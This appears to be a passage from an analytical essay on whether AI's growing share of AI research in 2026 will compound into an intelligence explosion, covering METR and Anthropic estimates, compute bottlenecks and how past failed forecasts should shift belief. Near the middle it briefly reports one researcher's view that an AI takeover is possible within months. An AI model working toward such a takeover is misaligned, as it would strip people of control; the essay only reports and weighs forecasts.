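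Anthropic has not published the figures, so his calculation relies on what the company had reason to do. Even if he is right, AI would have been an indirect cause of the extra spending, because it made the experiments more worthwhile. But somebody had to supply the chips, so a loop that needs them is less self-sufficient than METR's figure suggests.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration with two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause.

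In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

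On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under the policy, either observation or expectation is enough. But the statement is partly a forecast by a company with access to unpublished data, so it should not count as a second measurement confirming METR's.

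Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks the observed figures show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The published evidence supports her reading only if the central estimate is about right, because the lower bound of the confidence interval is 1.5.

### From lines of code to faster research

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Using a standard economic formula, Kwa calculated that this would multiply a researcher's total output by about 2.8, the square root of eight, if coding used to take half of the researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else.

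Under most of the assumptions Kwa tried about how well code substitutes for other research work, the gain stayed between 2.6 and 3.1. The eightfold increase in code rules out the case where the other work is an absolute bottleneck, because researchers would then have had no reason to write more than twice as much code, however fast AI made them.

The quality of the code matters more. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa found that a similar effect at Anthropic could reduce the gain to about two times. Researchers may also be writing programs they would never have bothered with before, which add little to their research. Counting lines of code therefore has the same weakness as counting scientific papers. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5 times, and says some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his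 assumptions and conclusion.

Overall progress speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Greenblatt:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its pace takes a 3.5-fold gain.

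Cotra worked backwards from METR's result and reached a much larger figure. AI models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If software had supplied half of the old rate of progress and the other half did not speed up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. She then assumed that labour and computing power matter equally in experiments, so labour would have to increase by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raised her estimate to about ten times.

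Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times, and Cotra was struck by how well this matched her estimate. The match is weak support, because people can badly misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff and used much worse models. Cotra's estimate also starts from METR's doubling, so it cannot confirm that the doubling happened.

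### Time horizons and prediction errors

Measurements from outside Anthropic also show an acceleration. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

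*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. The growth rate has therefore risen, as a forecast of runaway progress requires, whereas it never rose for chips.

The figures for the longest tasks are uncertain, however. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take. The new tasks were meant to make such measurements possible again. But even a precise time horizon measures only how capable the models are, not whether people or AI did the research that improved them.

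The other measurement comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reported how well its models predicted company code they had not seen. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated that the models' loss, a measure of their prediction error, had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate prediction error to the size of the model and the amount of data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

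This result is useful because it involves a different company and does not depend on benchmarks. But it covers less than a year and one kind of text, and the calculation does not identify the cause. People may have found better methods, AI may have found them, or OpenAI may have trained on more suitable data. A model that predicts code better is also not necessarily better at choosing which experiments to run.

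Together these measurements make it likely that AI progress sped up in 2026. They are weaker evidence that AI was the main cause, and they do not show that the rate will keep rising. If AI permanently doubled the speed of research but did not raise it further, progress would be faster but still exponential.

### When the loop would keep accelerating

Whether the rate keeps rising depends on how quickly software improvements get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. In Jones's model, this number is λ/β. If AI does all the research, it is above 1 exactly when the exponent r in the growth equation is above 1.

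Eth and Davidson judged from the history of AI algorithms that the ratio was probably somewhat above 1. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a quick slowdown and a strong runaway. Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress could have narrowed that range, but the company redacted them.

Suppose AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. After that doubling, the same chips can do twice as much research. For simplicity, suppose also that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

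With a ratio of 1.2, the next doubling needs about 1.8 times as much research as the last. Since research is now done at twice the previous rate, the doubling takes 11% less time. With a ratio of 0.8, the next doubling needs about 2.4 times as much research and takes 19% longer.

| Ratio | Exponent r | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
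| 1.2 | 1.17 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 6 months | 7.1 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient in either case. With the higher ratio, the equation would reach infinity after 4.6 years, but Ord's result on generation time rules this out for any loop in which each cycle takes at least some minimum time.

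Ord also points out that this kind of model describes an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. In the model, companies run more and more AI researchers on the same chips, but the researchers don't become smarter. Since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, he regards the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This requires a ratio above 1 and no bottleneck elsewhere in the loop.

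### Computing power and waiting time

Computing power for experiments is probably the most important limit. By Greenblatt's rule, ten times as much labour with the same computing power makes research only 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much labour makes it about 13 times as fast.

This could reverse the result of the first worked example. Suppose the ratio of 1.2 came from years in which labour and computing power grew equally fast. If only labour keeps growing, and it has a weight of 0.55, the effective ratio is 0.55 × 1.2, or 0.66. Each doubling then takes longer than the one before.

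Kwa estimates that computing power has so far grown about threefold a year, which by itself makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year. Progress can therefore keep accelerating for a while even if the software loop could not sustain it alone. But expanding computing power takes money, electricity and new chip factories, and AI does little to provide them.

Greenblatt's rule may also be wrong. It assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power, though with diminishing returns. If some ideas work only in very large models, extra labour cannot replace large experiments. But AI researchers might learn to get more information from small experiments, as people have often done when computing power was scarce.

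Training time limits how often new models can arrive, even with plenty of chips. Suppose a company spends three months on research for each new model and three months training it. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from six months to 3.3, so new models arrive less than twice as often. Companies can avoid part of this delay by testing ideas on small models and by improving a finished model with further training. They still have to wait for the next long training run to use an idea that must be part of the model from the start.

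Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence, because METR saw data on bottlenecks that the public has not. But a year is a short time, and a bottleneck may be hard to see while a company is still buying more computing power to relieve it.

### Tasks without checkable answers

Much of the measured progress is on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it in three, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. AI developers have concentrated on these subjects because they can automatically reward a model for correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

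In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

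One reply is that a few companies can complete the research loop by themselves, even if hospitals, courts and schools take decades to reorganise their work around AI. These companies understand the technology, profit from using it and have few old procedures to protect. At least one organisation has changed quickly: Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and eight times its old level two quarters later.

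Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks a takeover by AI systems is possible within six to twelve months.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is well supported for society at large, where people have usually been slow to adopt new technology. It is weaker for AI companies, except on open-ended tasks such as choosing a research direction, which is the part of the loop where AI has contributed least. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so AI's lag on such tasks does not mean that progress has stopped. If AI's research judgement remains much worse than its coding, people will have to review and direct a rapidly growing amount of machine-made work, and how fast they can do this will limit the speed of the loop.

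### Which old failures carry over

The most common failure in the table applies only partly to AI. Earlier technologies did almost none of the research that improved them, while AI now writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments in AI research. In 1985, computers could not do a chip designer's job. As of late 2026, AI can do much of the engineering in AI research, but not yet the job of choosing what to work on.

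Each generation of AI models has brought in customers and investors, and their money pays for the next one. AI therefore avoids the funding problem with Drexler's assembler, which was that developers had nothing to sell until it was finished.

Solomonoff left out factory delays, which still apply to hardware. Software improvements can run on existing chips, so a cycle of such improvements can go much faster, but only until it needs more computing power than its owners have.

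AI developers also face diminishing returns in improving algorithms, just as chip makers needed more and more researchers for each doubling. But better AI adds research labour without anyone having to hire and train people, and nobody yet knows which effect is stronger.

The automatic factories of the 1950s needed more technicians for set-up and maintenance as machines took over the routine work. Similarly, researchers at AI companies now spend less time writing code and more time deciding what agents should do and checking the results. The factory arrangement lasted for decades because the machines did not learn to do the technicians' jobs. AI developers are trying to automate the remaining jobs as well, and METR's "signs of life" suggest that they have begun to do so.

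Von Foerster and colleagues' formula failed because it treated a human choice as a constant. The AI loop also depends on choices, since companies decide how much computing power to give to research and governments can limit that amount. Tadepalli argues that his result supports such limits. If computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration, restricting it would slow the loop even after AI could do all of the researchers' work.

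## How far past false alarms should lower belief in an AI intelligence explosion

Forecasters have predicted runaway technology for more than a century, and it has not arrived by any of the predicted dates that have passed. These false alarms are modest evidence against an intelligence explosion ever happening and very weak evidence about whether one will happen in the next ten years. They are strong evidence against trusting the dates that forecasters give.

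### Searching a desk for a letter

A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked how many disappointments it should take before someone who thinks an event is inevitable decides that it isn't coming. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works out the answer for a simpler case. A man is looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in his desk. The desk has eight drawers, each equally likely to hold the letter. He opens them one at a time and finds nothing.

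Suppose a man is searching the eight drawers of a desk for a letter that has an 80% chance of being there. This is like searching ten equally likely drawers, two of them locked, where the locked drawers represent the chance that the letter is elsewhere. After four empty drawers, six remain and he can open four of them, so the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%. But the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven empty drawers, three remain and he can open only one, so both chances are 33%.

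Falk and colleagues gave this problem and a similar one, about waiting for a late-night bus, to 61 students. None got the numbers right, and about two-thirds of the answers relied on one of two shortcuts. Some students left the chance for the whole desk at 80%, however many drawers were empty. Others left the chance for each drawer at 10%, so that after seven empty drawers the desk had only a 10% chance instead of 33%. People make similar mistakes about AI. A believer who says that an intelligence explosion is only a matter of time ignores the years that have passed without one, and a sceptic who lowers its probability by a fixed amount for every missed date gives those dates too much weight.

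Suppose that in 1960 someone gave an intelligence explosion an 80% chance, spread evenly over the 200 years to 2160, and gave "never" the other 20%. By 2026, 66 years without an explosion have eliminated 26.4 of the 80 percentage points. That leaves 53.6 points for an explosion and 20 for never, so the probability that one ever happens falls to 53.6/73.6, or about 73%. Over the same period, the probability that one happens in the next ten years rises from 4% to 4/73.6, or about 5.4%.

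The rise comes from assuming a fixed end date. If an explosion must arrive by 2160 or not at all, each year without one concentrates the remaining probability in fewer years. Falk and colleagues also considered a searcher who forgets which drawers he has opened and may try the same one twice, in which case both chances fall. The equivalent for AI is an explosion with no deadline that, if it is possible at all, has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. After 66 years without one, belief that it will ever happen falls from 80% to 74%, and belief that it will happen in the next ten years falls from 3.9% to 3.6%. Nobody knows of a deadline for AI, so the rise is not a reason to expect an explosion soon. In both versions, the chance for the next decade barely changes.

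The number of years the original forecast covered matters much more. If the person in 1960 had spread the 80% over only 70 years, to 2030, their belief that an intelligence explosion will ever happen would now be down to 19%. Anyone as confident as Good was about the late twentieth century should therefore have lost most of that confidence, unless they had some other reason for it. But Good's argument didn't imply 1978 or 1994, so missing those dates is strong evidence against his timetable and only weak evidence against the loop.

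### Laplace's rule and Davidson's prior

The 80% and the 200 years are made-up numbers. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids having to choose such numbers. His rule of succession assumes that each try has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next try succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each of the 66 years without an intelligence explosion counts as a failure, the chance of one is 1 in 68 for next year and about 13% for the next decade.

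Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, showed that this calculation starts from implausibly high odds and depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have accepted those odds in the 1950s. If each try lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first ten years falls to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%.

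Davidson estimated when developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as any person and at no greater cost. An intelligence explosion is a different event that could start before AGI or never start, but the same arithmetic applies to any event that people have long expected and not yet seen.

He kept the structure of Laplace's rule and replaced its 50% with a first-year chance based on experience with comparable projects. Write that chance as 1/N. With the setting Davidson prefers for how fast failures should change the estimate, the chance of success in the next m years, after n years of failure, is:

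m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice is 300.

| First-year chance | Next ten years, at the start | Next ten years, after 66 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 in 300 (Davidson's central choice) | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

A long run of failures greatly lowers the estimated chance of success only for someone who expected success almost at once. For someone who started with a 1 in 300 chance per year, it lowers the chance for the next decade by half a percentage point, so the final estimate is low mainly because it started low. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence against getting it by 2036. He also concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected from the outset that it would take hundreds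 or thousands of years.

The answer then depends on the first-year chance, which is hard to estimate. Davidson estimated it from four kinds of comparable events. One was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field was trying to develop, and his 11 examples had a median completion time of 75 years. He called the arguments from all four fairly weak, favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and thought others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

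It may also be better to count tries by growth in research effort or computing power than by calendar year. If a try is a given percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used to develop AI, recent years contain many more tries than the 1960s did, because both have grown so fast. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036, starting from the end of 2020, was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% for research effort and 15% for computing power.

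The starting year raises a similar problem. People did nearly all AI research until the 2020s, so the loop in Good's argument was not running, and most of the 66 years without an explosion are little evidence against one. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, starting the count in 2025 hardly changes the result. But for someone who puts the chance at 1 in 20 in the first year that AI does a large part of the research, the chance over the next decade is about 11% counting from 1960 and about a third counting from 2025.

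### When direct evidence outweighs the prior

Davidson describes his prior as a reasonable belief for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly reports on the resources going into AI research and the news that AGI has not arrived. He acknowledged that the prior was too high for the years just after 2021, because the best AI of the time was nowhere near AGI. The prior doesn't account for what AI systems can do, so it could also be too low now that AI writes most of the code at a leading laboratory and METR has found that the laboratory is progressing about twice as fast as before.

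The effect of such evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the chance of an explosion within ten years is 2.7%, as in the table, the odds are about 1 to 36. Suppose that if an explosion were that close, AI would have a 60% chance of doing as much of its own research as it does today.

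One reader thinks there would be only a 5% chance of seeing this evidence if no intelligence explosion were coming. That gives a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises the probability of an explosion from 2.7% to about 25%. Another reader puts the chance at 30%, thinking AI could easily automate coding and then settle into fast but steady progress. That gives a ratio of 2, which raises the probability from 2.7% to about 5%.

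These two readers can agree completely about the history of false alarms and still disagree about how often AI would automate this much research without a runaway. That disagreement changes the estimated probability of an intelligence explosion by 20 percentage points, while 66 years of failure change it by half a point. Neither reader should multiply the odds again for each of AI's share of the code, benchmark scores, and faster progress, because these overlap heavily.

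### The case for a strong discount

Forecasters have repeatedly been overconfident, including von Foerster and colleagues, Good, Kahn and Wiener, and Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty. All of them knew their subjects well, so expertise does little to prevent overconfidence. When a forecaster today gives a narrow range of years for an intelligence explosion, it is sensible to make that range several times wider, in both directions.

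Shared motives are another reason for distrust. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that a common social pattern is probably at work, because so many people have expected technology to destroy civilisation and the ideas have spread in such similar ways. Some Astral Codex Ten readers defended a rule of thumb that most threats come to nothing when the people announcing them stand to gain from being believed. AI companies stand to gain if investors believe their product will soon transform the world.

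The expert consensus found in surveys may partly repeat the views of earlier singularity writers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used surveys of experts to argue that human-level AI was likely by the middle of this century. Fisher and Severini point out that people who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to answer. In the more recent of the surveys, only 31% of those asked replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run.

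Likelihood ratios show how much this argument can lower belief in an intelligence explosion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance of an explosion in the next ten years, and then a forecaster predicts one in that period. Each forecaster below would make that prediction in 90% of the cases where an explosion was coming within ten years.

| How often the forecaster raises the alarm when no explosion is close | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate |
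|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 9 | 32% |
| 60% of the time | 1.5 | 7% |
| 90% of the time | 1 | 5% |

The forecaster in the bottom row is like a smoke detector that goes off whether or not there is a fire. Its alarm is not evidence for or against a fire. One commenter on the blog went further and suggested that predictions of AI doom should make doom seem less likely. That would follow only if forecasters were less likely to raise the alarm when the danger was real.

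A bad track record can therefore make a forecaster's alarm worthless as evidence without changing the reader's own estimate. It also does not weaken any evidence the forecaster presents that others can check. Palladium similarly concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge apart from the general trend.

The argument from motives also fits some warnings better than others. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, left his job at Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI. Warnings from people who give something up, as he did, deserve more weight than warnings that help to sell shares.

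### Dates that stay twenty years away

Throughout the 1960s, Good expected a wait of close to twenty years. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander cites a rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years ahead. Thirty years is near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that the forecaster will probably have retired. If forecasters choose dates this way, their dates reflect what sounds reasonable to say and are not evidence about AI.

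In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts were no different from other people in this respect. They found no support for the popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before they would die, in time to save them.

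Most of the predictions fell outside the suspicious cluster around 20 years. Receding dates can also be rational. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year has a median wait of 20 years, and will still have one after a decade without AI. With Davidson's prior, each empty year lengthens the median wait by a year, so the median date should recede by two years for every year that passes. The early forecasters were right to move their dates but wrong to attach such narrow margins to each new one.

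The AI researcher Katja Grace's surveys of experts in 2016 and 2022 allow a better test, because they used the same questions and the same definition of an expert. She asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a good school essay. If the experts had learned nothing new between the surveys, dates based on real knowledge would have stayed the same, while dates chosen only for being a comfortable distance away would have moved six years later. Alexander found that the median date moved three years later, which suggests that the forecasts reflected both real knowledge and a preference for a comfortable distance.

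Experts' answers also depended on whether they were asked about tasks or occupations. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but for every occupation it was 2138.

More recently, several well-known forecasts have moved closer. A 2020 report by Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a median of 2052 for transformative AI, and two years later she changed it to 2040. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the expected date for general AI, by a definition that is fairly easy to meet, moved about 25 years earlier in three years. These changes don't make the new dates correct, and the Metaculus date also moved many years later at one point in that period. But neither change would be expected if forecasts always put AI the same number of years away.

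### How many independent alarms were there?

A long list of failed forecasts may contain few independent mistakes. Muehlhauser sorted 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that 46 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who came together in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who read the same mailing lists and borrow one another's arguments tend to be wrong together, so 18 failures by such a group would count for much less than 18 independent ones.

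The alarms also came in waves. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. For the years from 1971 to 1992, the collection contained only three forecasts of human-level AI, two of them by Moravec. It evidently omitted some, including Solomonoff's in 1985, but the drop from the 1960s is clear. A second boom in the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task, such as configuring a computer order. At a 1984 meeting, senior AI researchers warned that expectations were too high and might lead to an "AI winter".

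This reply weakens the claim that dozens of independent thinkers have raised false alarms, but it also means that the many people now predicting an intelligence explosion may represent only a few independent opinions.

People are also more likely to remember predictions that failed spectacularly. Many histories of AI mention Simon's twenty-year prediction. Far fewer mention that J. C. R. Licklider, another computing pioneer, wrote in the same year that people and computers would work as partners until machines could think alone, a period that might last 10 years or 500. Most early AI papers predicted no date.

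Some people were sceptical for good reasons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different kind of computer, in which components performed functions as a group rather than individually. At the same meeting, when Minsky offered to bet on what a computer might eventually do, the engineer John Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Two years later, Shannon wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from brain-like networks within the next decade or two. Both of Shannon's judgements look very good today.

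Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject in the 1960s, but that after 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that nobody can really know how they would have reacted without hindsight. He judges that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Shannon looked at what the machines could do and saw what they lacked, so he did not need a general rule about false alarms. His method would lead to a different answer when the machines improve.

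Sceptics have also made failed forecasts. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, a literal feedback loop. Modis, who predicted that progress would slow, also fitted an S-curve to internet use and concluded in 2005 that it would level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini report that about 92% of Americans now use the internet. Modis had presented the figure as a rough illustration, which makes the error more forgivable, but the same is true of many of the early alarms.

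### The argument from coffee

Some people dismiss the dangers of AI by recalling earlier panics about harmless things, such as warnings from kings and alcohol sellers that coffee would ruin society. In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared this reasoning to meeting somebody who wrongly believed that halibut were not fish, and concluding that AI must be a fish. His point was that one false claim is no evidence about an unrelated one. He added that many prophecies of mass death had come true, including those about the Second World War and AIDS.

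His logic is better than his examples. As one reader pointed out, people could say that nobody had predicted those disasters far in advance. The logic also works better against coffee than against Good or Solomonoff. They forecast that machines would improve machines, the same loop that people expect now, so their failures are relevant, but how relevant depends on why they failed. If they failed because computers could not do research, the old cases become less similar to the present one as AI does more of it, but if they failed because forecasters are too impressed by simple curves, the similarity remains.

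Alexander's readers suggested better versions of the argument. Several took it to mean that experts are bad at predicting the effects of new technology. Others replied that people remember experts' humiliating mistakes much better than warnings that helped prevent a disaster. Their example was the "millennium bug", a fault in how many computers stored dates. Programmers spent years fixing it before 2000, and many people now remember it as a false alarm. But another reader recalled that about half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare, and surprisingly little went wrong even there.

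Old forecasts are hard to score when they were warnings that changed people's behaviour. This is a problem with the 1960 population paper, whose authors wanted people to prove them wrong. But it does not excuse Good or Vinge, because nobody in 1978 or 1994 knew how to start an intelligence explosion, so their warnings could not have prevented one.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Since about 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated what AI can do. Alexander compared Grace's surveys with events up to 2023. The 352 experts in the 2016 survey did well, with six milestones arriving earlier than their median date and six later. The 2022 panel did badly. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than expected and none on time or later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon.

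Some of these events had already happened when the experts answered. They expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program had already beaten top professionals in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five milestones that the experts had placed four to ten years away. The largest error became clear by 2026, when AI systems were proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. The 2022 panel had expected this in 2037, and the 2016 panel had expected it in 2066.

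People who forecast for prizes had a more balanced record. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions and found no overall bias, because the forecasters' underestimates of AI's benchmark scores offset their overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that some of the non-benchmark measures had much to do with AI, since one of them tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

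In a survey, 421 people, most of them early in their careers and many with some experience in AI, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (1 = score set by human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
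| Extremely hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| Professional cybersecurity challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

OpenAI raised its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons. The forecasters had also given this only a 30% chance. Their predictions were close on two of the five benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on two. Although they expected extraordinary progress, they predicted only about half of the three companies' revenue.

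Benchmark scores and sales can rise faster than expected because companies spend more, so people who underestimated AI did not necessarily underestimate the chance of a runaway. Alexander also warns against using uncertainty in one direction only. Someone who thinks forecasters fall for hype will move every date later, while someone who thinks they assume too little change will move every date earlier. Forecasters have made both errors since 1960, so a general distrust of them justifies a wider range of dates but not moving the middle of that range in either direction.

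The 2025 survey also shows that a good short-term record is weak evidence for a long-term forecast. People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well on the year's questions as those who expected it later. Some of those with later dates may expect benchmark scores to rise just as quickly but doubt that high scores bring machines close to replacing researchers. One more year of accurate benchmark forecasts would not show which group is right.
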